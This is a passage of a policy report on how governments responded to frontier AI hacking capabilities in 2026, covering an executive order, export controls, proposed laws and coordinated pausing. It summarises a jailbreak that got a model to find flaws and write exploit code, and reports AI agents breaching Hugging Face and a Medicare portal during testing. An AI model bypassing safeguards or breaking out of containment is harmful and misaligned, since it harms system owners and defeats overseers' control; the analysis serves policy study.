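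Those earlier talks make it hard to say what persuaded the officials. They could not have checked Anthropic's technical report in a day. None of its examples dealt specifically with banks, although one browser attack would have let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. The officials must have acted either on evidence Anthropic had shown them privately or largely on the company's word. They did so even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the company was fighting in court.

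A warning to banks needs little proof, because a bank loses little by checking its defences. Regulators also had experience with cyberattacks, since they already required banks to hold some capital against losses from them.

Other countries' regulators soon did the same. Bloomberg reported that the Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April and that the Bank of England planned to meet bank and insurance executives. Britain could also examine the model through its AI Security Institute.

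The following week, finance officials from around the world gathered in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. War in the Middle East dominated the talks, but Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) reported that Mythos added "a layer of dread" and that there were "far more questions than answers" about the model. Most of the governments there had no access to Mythos, so they could not answer those questions.

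### Europe asks for access

The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, took almost eight weeks to negotiate access. On 1 June it confirmed to CNBC that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic, according to the marketing trade site PPC Land. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission wanted a clearer idea of the risks and that Mythos was "not one off", because other powerful models were coming.

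People familiar with the talks told CNBC that Anthropic had said it needed the US government's permission to share the model. The US government generally opposed giving the model to other governments because it wanted to remain the leader in AI, so the Commission had to ask Washington as well as Anthropic. The terms of the agreement were still unclear on 1 June. The Commission had less difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it could already access in May.

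The negotiations show why evidence of danger may fail to bring governments together. A model that can break into foreign computer systems is a threat, but it is also useful to the government that controls it. Strong evidence of that ability may convince that government to take the danger seriously and, for the same reason, to keep the model from others. Other governments must then decide how to respond without being able to test the model. The British institute had tested Mythos Preview in April, however, so US reluctance was not absolute.

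### CAISI's agreements with developers

The main US body for testing frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

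The new agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers can then measure capabilities they might otherwise miss because the model refuses their requests.

White House officials were already planning a larger response and had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early ideas the week before, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models, but not the power to block their release. The White House's cyber office was also working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state or local governments used them.

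### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, published in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with four steps:

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
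2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will get the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

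The order counts the 30 days back from the date when trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe the period as a review before public release. Public release could come a day or months after that date. If the order had been in force in April, the government could have had Mythos Preview for up to 30 days before the members of Project Glasswing got it, and could have helped choose those members.

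The order also says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Developers can stay out of the process, and the order does not specify what they must do if the government finds a problem. When the government restricted models in June, it used export controls instead.

The law firm Ropes & Gray thinks companies could still come to be expected to join the voluntary process, since those that stay out may face informal pressure once their peers take part. But a consultant quoted by PPC Land expects that companies that already test carefully will join and gain the government's approval, while less careful ones will decline and suffer no consequences.

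The NSA's threshold resembles the thresholds in developers' safety frameworks, but outsiders cannot check it. Ropes & Gray points out that even developers may not know in advance whether a model meets it, and that the public has no chance to comment on the criteria. Keeping the test questions secret prevents developers from tuning their models to them, but the government does not need to hide what kind of ability the threshold represents. If the government announced that a model was covered, a rival would learn that the NSA was worried, but not what the model had done.

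In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of comments by think tank staff, Rosen and O'Brien identify further gaps. The benchmark covers only hacking, so the government may miss dangers in biology or automated research. Independent testers have no apparent role in the benchmarking process. O'Brien also wants the process to include models that a company keeps for its own use, which may be its most capable. The early-access step suits these models poorly because it depends on a planned release.

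### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The order separately told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that volunteer. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm the flaws are real, and decide which patches come first. This could spare maintainers some duplicate reports like those Anthropic sent them.

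The clearinghouse will not help much where nobody has time to install the patches. School districts and water plants are among the operators that struggle to do so, according to an analysis by Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, cited by PPC Land. The federal government has also cut its cybersecurity workforce substantially. Ferren suggests that the Treasury got a leading role partly because it is one of the few departments that still have enough cybersecurity staff.

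### What changed after the May draft

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order in late May, and the White House had invited leading AI executives. He cancelled the signing, saying the order could have hurt American competitiveness, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*.

Reports disagree about how much the order then changed. Axios describes the abandoned version as stricter, while *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls it "nearly identical" to the signed one. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the texts and finds two notable differences, both in the part about new models. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of early access, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14. The signed order also added the commerce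 secretary, whose department includes CAISI, to the officials to be consulted.

The dispute may have been larger than the similar texts suggest. A source told Axios that some people had pushed for a mandatory process, and that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still advised Trump, secured a voluntary one. Sacks also won the shorter access period and helped press for the clause ruling out licences. Evidence of hacking ability had led the government to consider testing, but it did not persuade everyone who thought a mandatory process would be too burdensome.

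### A framework the public cannot read

The order left many details to a voluntary framework, which officials finished by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The benchmark was always going to be classified, but the order did not say the framework would be, and many observers expected to see it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

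On 4 August, officials went through the framework with selected companies. People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not publish, if they have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. While the government has a model, it must limit which employees can use it, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of access. Officials from several offices take part in the review.

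The administration encouraged companies to submit models that were close to public release. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what people will be able to do with it, but leaves the developer less time to change it if the government finds a danger.

Open models are exempt (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption is easier to defend while these models are less capable than the best closed ones, but early testing is especially valuable for open models because their developers cannot withdraw them once released. The administration was considering whether to extend the framework to them, according to *SCOOP* (2026) in The Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet.

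The same report gives two defences of the secrecy: national security and the framework still being in flux. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, replies there that the government may have good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. That distinction seems right, because publishing who reviews a model, how long they may keep it and how a company can appeal would not help anyone build or misuse one.

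Critics on the left and right who disagree about regulation agree that the White House should publish its AI framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, fears a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies can read it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

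In a 9 September letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories included R Street and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, along with Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules. Secrecy may also reduce participation, since Semafor found that companies worried that firms left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a process they knew little about.

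Others have tried to force the government to disclose more:

- In August, senators asked the administration to explain its standards for restricting models. The letter, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), requested an unclassified answer within 30 days.
- On 1 September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the process. In Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, without any oversight from Congress.
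- The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government has also become more secretive about its test results. In June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees. On 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) sent the White House a letter about the reports.

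If CAISI does not publish its findings, US officials can still use them, but other companies and governments have no new reason to act. A US agency could publish summaries, as the British institute does, without revealing its test questions.

### How much Mythos Preview changed US policy

Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That order had required developers of powerful models to run safety tests and share the results with the government before release. Seventeen months later, Trump signed a narrower, voluntary version. Some testing continued in between because CAISI kept its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but Ropes & Gray calls the new order the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before release.

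The timing suggests that Mythos Preview was an important cause of the order. Trump signed it eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and the order's benchmark measures the ability that Anthropic had demonstrated. Axios presents the order as an attempt to strengthen cyber defences as models like Mythos expose weaknesses. According to PPC Land's summary, experts at the Council on Foreign Relations consider concern about Mythos one of the factors that directly accelerated the order. These are mostly outsiders' judgements, and the order itself mentions no company or model, only "new national security considerations".

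Officials had other reasons to act. In May, more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Steve Bannon, urged him to test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Trump was also about to visit China, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) mentions reports that the two countries might coordinate on AI. The White House's summary of the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents it as a way to protect infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI.

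Mythos Preview probably affected the timing and focus of the government's response more than its strictness. Without the model, Bannon and his allies might still have asked for testing, but officials would have had less reason to concentrate on hacking or to act so quickly. Concern about competitiveness then kept the process voluntary. Officials were responding to a demonstration and to Anthropic's decision to withhold the model, not to a formal threshold, since Anthropic had none for hacking. They wrote their own threshold only afterwards.

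### The weaker response on biology

The precautions Anthropic took against biological weapons in May 2025 appear to have had no comparable effect on governments. Nine months later, the company itself thought it had only a weak case that others should act. Officials may have discussed the danger privately with developers, but Executive Order 14409 left biological weapons out of the benchmark.

The difference in evidence is one likely reason, but the two announcements also had different implications for officials. In 2025 Anthropic put its model on sale with new filters, which implied that it had the danger under control. In 2026 it kept the model from the public and said that other companies would soon have similar ones, so governments had limited time to prepare. They could also warn banks, which could do more about the danger in a few weeks than any group of organisations could do about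 biological weapons.

Rosen and O'Brien's colleague Theo Bearman wants the government to consider biological, chemical and other dangers when it decides which models are covered. Adding biology to the benchmark would be simple in principle, but the 30-day access period suits hacking tests much better. At GPT-6.2 Astra's typical speed, testers could complete twelve consecutive runs on the British institute's hardest network in under eight days. The laboratory trial with novices took about eight months from its first session to its published results, so even the 90 days in the May draft would have been too short. The government would have to rely on quicker biology tests, which leave the danger uncertain, or start testing long before a model was ready for release.

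## How governments respond with restrictions and laws

The review process that President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026 was voluntary, and the order expressly created no mandatory licence for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it turned both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known case of the United States using export controls on a particular frontier model.

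### The Fable 5 shutdown

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters that block most hacking work, and gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks.

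Amazon's researchers then found a narrower way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report and acted within days of the launch.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's letter arrives at 5:21 pm, and Anthropic disables both models worldwide |
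| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of named organisations, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws all the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with an additional filter |

The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The government also set the terms of the partial return two weeks later. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the second letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

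### What evidence officials had

The first letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible bypass. It had seen a demonstration, and a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It described the flaws in the demonstration as few, minor and already known.

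Others described the bypass as much more serious. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press reports that an American company had warned senior officials that the bypass gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Axios reported that the administration also maintained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously. Outsiders had little independent evidence for judging between these accounts.

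Anthropic later supported its account by giving the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit could reproduce it, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic argued that the findings therefore added little marginal risk. Sceptics had made the same kind of argument about Mythos Preview in April, when they said that cheaper models could also find the flaws it had found.

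The comparison is good evidence that the flaws Amazon found were not alarming in themselves, but weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless, because officials cannot tell from a few examples what else would get past the filter. Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence.

Anthropic says CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, one part of the Commerce Department praised safeguards that another part had treated as inadequate. Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials to withdraw the controls.

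The new filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would still have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. The real risk is probably lower, because Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse and says that the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

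### Doubt about safeguards as a trigger

Officials already knew that the underlying model was very good at hacking, but their confidence in its safeguards changed between 9 and 12 June. Capability thresholds set the point at which a model needs safeguards, but they give little guidance on how badly those safeguards must fail before someone should withdraw the model. The government's classified benchmark, still unfinished in June, measures hacking ability, so it would not have helped with that decision either.

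Anthropic acknowledged this gap, writing that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion and probably on the second.

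A shared scale would help, but the first criterion has a weakness common to measures of marginal risk. A jailbreak's score falls as rival models improve. Officials would also want someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

In this case, Amazon took the evidence to the government, and Anthropic, the developer, argued that the danger was overstated. The designers of thresholds had expected the developer to find a danger and persuade others to act. Amazon had some credibility because it sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and lost that business during the shutdown, although it also develops its own models.

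One report led to a worldwide shutdown, which could make companies more reluctant to share what they find. A developer that expects a similar response has a reason to keep a bypass secret while it works on a fix, though its competitors have a reason to publicise it.

### The legal basis for the order

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports without creating a rule for other companies. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows controls where goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

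Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had previously treated a model's weights, but not the model itself, as something it could control. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they did not receive the underlying technology or code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The regulation on military intelligence concerns specific countries, but the letter covered every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic in the United States.

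Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster results by cooperating than by going to court. That is sensible advice for one company, but if every developer follows it, courts will have few chances to decide how far the government's power extends.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

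OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the day that Mythos 5 partly returned. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but the administration asked it to start with a small group of partners whose names OpenAI had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" for users. The company complied but, according to the risk analysis firm RANE, objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default".

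The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI had waited 12 days, well within the 30 days of early access that the executive order allowed. But the government had not yet settled the procedure, so OpenAI could not have known how long it would wait or what result would end the review.

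No public finding explains why GPT-5.6 needed a restricted launch. Officials were still evaluating security concerns, and they may have asked for the delay only because a new model from a leading developer was likely to be good at hacking. OpenAI's cooperation is weak evidence that it agreed with them, because it had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market, and a two-week delay was minor by comparison.

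### The argument over "de facto licensing"

Critics argue that these two cases, together with the secret review framework, amount to a licensing system that Congress never approved. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the process voluntary "in name only" because the export controls implicitly threaten any developer that declines to take part. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, published by the legal site Just Security before the shutdown, argued that courts would quickly block mandatory licensing without a plausible basis in statute. The Commerce Department cited a statute on 12 June, so the dispute is now about whether export law allows the department's actions.

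Some people who consider it reasonable to review models before release, including AI governance consultant Michelle De Mooy, worry about the lack of published standards. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes following older export rules, which published the encryption key length that required a licence but kept the government's assessment methods classified. De Mooy also wants a fixed time limit, written reasons, a right of appeal, and release by default when the time runs out unless the government invokes a specific legal power.

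Such discretion leaves room for favouritism. By August, about 100 organisations had early access through the government's process, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving only one political party a new model before an election, or holding back one company's model while clearing that of a rival in which the president's family had invested. The government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a federal judge had found the Pentagon's earlier designation of the company as a supply-chain risk to be an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration denied that this dispute had anything to do with the export controls.

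Just Security raises a different danger, that the largest developers may like the arrangement. If officials and a few companies choose the "trusted partners" together, those companies can use the government's approval to protect their market position. OpenAI's complaint about GPT-5.6 suggests that at least one large developer found the process burdensome, though it objected to the process becoming the norm, not to government testing in general.

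The best argument for the government is that it had to act within days. If the bypass had been as serious as officials feared, attackers could have used it immediately, while writing a rule or passing a law would have taken months. The controls were also easy to reverse. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

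Acting quickly also had drawbacks. Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else, and Axios reported that allied countries' cyber defences suffered. If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker could have done the same work with Kimi K2.7, which a letter to Anthropic could not restrict. RANE warns that limits on American models could help Chinese companies sell competing ones.

The need for speed justifies an emergency power, but not keeping its rules secret or leaving it without a time limit. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law, and the Center for American Progress would accept a temporary power to restrict models if courts could review it. But in October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished. By December, a White House body called the SI Force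 had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, so the executive branch was still adding requirements while Congress debated.

### What existing laws attach to thresholds

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act has similar rules, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to comply. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging across US states and other countries on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

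| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations; the developer must notify the European Commission |
| Framework | The developer publishes it, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk | Much the same | The developer sends it to the EU's AI Office, with a report on each model |
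| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Power to stop a model | None specific to dangerous models | None specific to dangerous models | The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it |

These laws use the amount of computing power used in training to determine which models are covered, and largely rely on the developer's own capability thresholds to determine what it must do about them. In California, a company can be fined if its model crosses one of its thresholds and it ignores the safeguards it promised, even though the state never had to decide whether the threshold was set correctly. De Mooy points out that compute works only as a first screen, because better methods let developers build stronger models with less of it, and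 further training after the initial run can add abilities with little additional compute.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. As a result, a developer in either state can report that its model is dangerous, follow its own framework, and release the model.

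The EU's power to withdraw a model is much stronger on paper. Developers that sign the Code also commit to defining risk levels by what a model can do, and to holding back any model whose risks they judge unacceptable. But the developer makes the first assessment, so the Commission would have to trust that assessment or test the model itself. The Commission's slow negotiations over Mythos Preview suggest that it may be hard to get evidence about a model that a company has not put on sale in Europe.

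### Three bills before Congress

Congress began in June with a broad discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft included a voluntary federal testing programme and would have blocked some state laws on AI development for three years. On 23 July, a bipartisan group introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the seven-week gap between the draft and the bill as surprisingly short.

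By December, there were three serious proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in what the government must find before it can act.

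| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| What would let the state block a model | A finding that it is dangerous, without a binding federal safety standard to measure it against | The absence of approval, which every advanced model would need before release | Failure to meet government safety standards, or a judgement by the commerce secretary that it is unacceptably dangerous |
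| Direct limits on the pace of development | None | None | CAISI could limit how fast capabilities or inputs grow, and require human oversight |

The FRONTIER Act would put most of the burden of proof on the government. The bill's July text, which predates the revision, defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). This is a risk threshold, so officials would struggle to apply it to biological weapons.

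Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing a model, so unclear evidence could keep the model off the market unless the regulator accepted good filters as sufficient. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. It could also make that approach easier to challenge, since a developer would know which law the government was using.

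The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, whereas the MONITOR Act's licensing rule applies at release. Automated AI research would speed up development most during internal use. CAISI could also use its power to limit growth in response to fast progress alone, without evidence that a particular model could help build a weapon. Fast progress is closer to what Anthropic's threshold for AI research is meant to measure. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

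The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would give them a reason to be careful even when no regulator has found a danger. Its main weakness is that most measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The bill has one Republican backer, Maloy, and is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. The revised FRONTIER Act lacks that support because Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-led the original, has not formally joined it.

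Developers are trying to influence these laws. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. Such a bill is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models. The criticism comes from one journalist and several advocates, but it gives officials a reason to judge a developer's warnings separately from the laws it proposes.

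### Incidents as a rival trigger

Lawmakers calling for new powers have often pointed to incidents rather than test results. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to shut their models down. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Lieu's office, justifies the bill by saying the danger "is no longer theoretical", citing the Fable case and the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

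The administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release only 15 days before. The breach happened while OpenAI was testing the model, so a review of what the public could do with it might not have prevented the breach. Laws that apply only at release would not cover such incidents either.

The Hugging Face incident quickly led to more specific demands. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate asking for binding government safety standards with mandatory independent audits, citing the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts. Congress had already taken up frontier AI before the incident, as the June draft shows, but the incident changed what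 some lawmakers wanted the law to cover.

Australia reacted to an incident on its own systems. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November 2026 article in the technology magazine Information Age, reports that in June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A test of the same agent in a simulated network would probably have drawn much less attention in Australia, even if the test had shown greater ability.

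An incident is persuasive because the victim can confirm it and nobody has to imagine how a laboratory result would carry over to the real world. It also makes a particular government responsible for responding. But it can be a poor measure of danger. A breach with minor effects does not show how much damage the model could have done, and a serious weakness may cause no incident for years. An incident can also draw attention to the wrong problem. The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches showed that a developer had failed to contain its own agents, but they provide little evidence about whether a criminal could misuse the released model.

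Governments can respond to an incident only if someone tells them about it. OpenAI did not inform Australia until September, about three months after the breach. California's law might not have required a report even if the breach had happened there, because its definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers learn about incidents first, as they do about test results, so a government that prefers to act on incidents still relies on developers to volunteer information unless the law requires prompt and broad reporting.

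## Agreeing on joint limits among developers and states

Under a joint limit, several developers would hold back at the same point, so that none fell behind the others by being careful. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 GovAI paper by Alaga and Schuett, describes a possible scheme in which all frontier developers would pause related work whenever one of them found a sufficiently dangerous ability in a model.

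### A pause triggered by a test

The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
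5. Developers resume work once they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Developers would also restrict access to similar models already on sale and stop publishing related research. They could not publish the weights of frontier models at all.

Earlier that year, the Future of Life Institute had asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months, whatever their tests showed. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused, as Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, recalls. Alaga and Schuett asked for less, because developers would stop only after one of them had found something. They described four versions:

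| Version | Who tests | What makes developers comply | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or third parties | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | A contract with penalties, which the developers police themselves | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the developers | Contracts with the auditor, which monitors them | The auditor |
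| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A regulator that can investigate and fine | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett considered voluntary pausing the easiest version to start and the least reliable. They wanted legal requirements eventually, but thought a mutual auditor best balanced what would help with what companies might accept.

The choice of tester matters because a pause could cost a company billions of dollars. A developer that tests its own models has a reason to test them leniently. A leading company might report a false alarm to hold back its competitors, and a trailing one might want a pause so it can catch up. A single auditor would apply the same tests to everyone, but the companies would have to trust its judgement.

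Alaga and Schuett left open which models count as "similar". They suggested comparing design, size, training data or computing power, but those criteria could have led to long disputes in April 2026. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview in hacking tests, yet OpenAI could have pointed to many differences in how it built the model. It would be simpler to call two models similar if they fail the same test, though every developer would then have to let the auditor test its unreleased models.

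The auditor would also need to confirm that a developer releases the same model it submitted for testing. The version of GPT-4 that outside testers examined in 2023 differed from the one OpenAI released. The auditor could compare digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights. But developers often update a model after release, and each update could require a new test.

### Why a blurred threshold weakens cooperation

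Even developers that all want to avoid a disaster may fail to hold back if they do not know how much restraint would prevent one. Suppose five developers each choose whether to hold back. Holding back lowers a developer's payoff by 4, and a disaster lowers every developer's payoff by 10.

If everyone knows that all five developers must hold back to prevent the disaster, each one knows that it would cause the disaster by going ahead while the other four hold back. It would save 4 but lose 10, so none has a reason to change its mind once all five are holding back. They still need to trust one another, because restraint is wasted if anyone else goes ahead.

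If the number of developers that must hold back to prevent disaster is equally likely to be any number from one to five, each developer that holds back cuts the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points. That reduction is worth only 0.2 × 10 = 2 to that developer.

| Developers holding back | Chance of disaster | Expected loss if holding back | Expected loss if going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 10 |
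| 1 | 80% | 12 | 8 |
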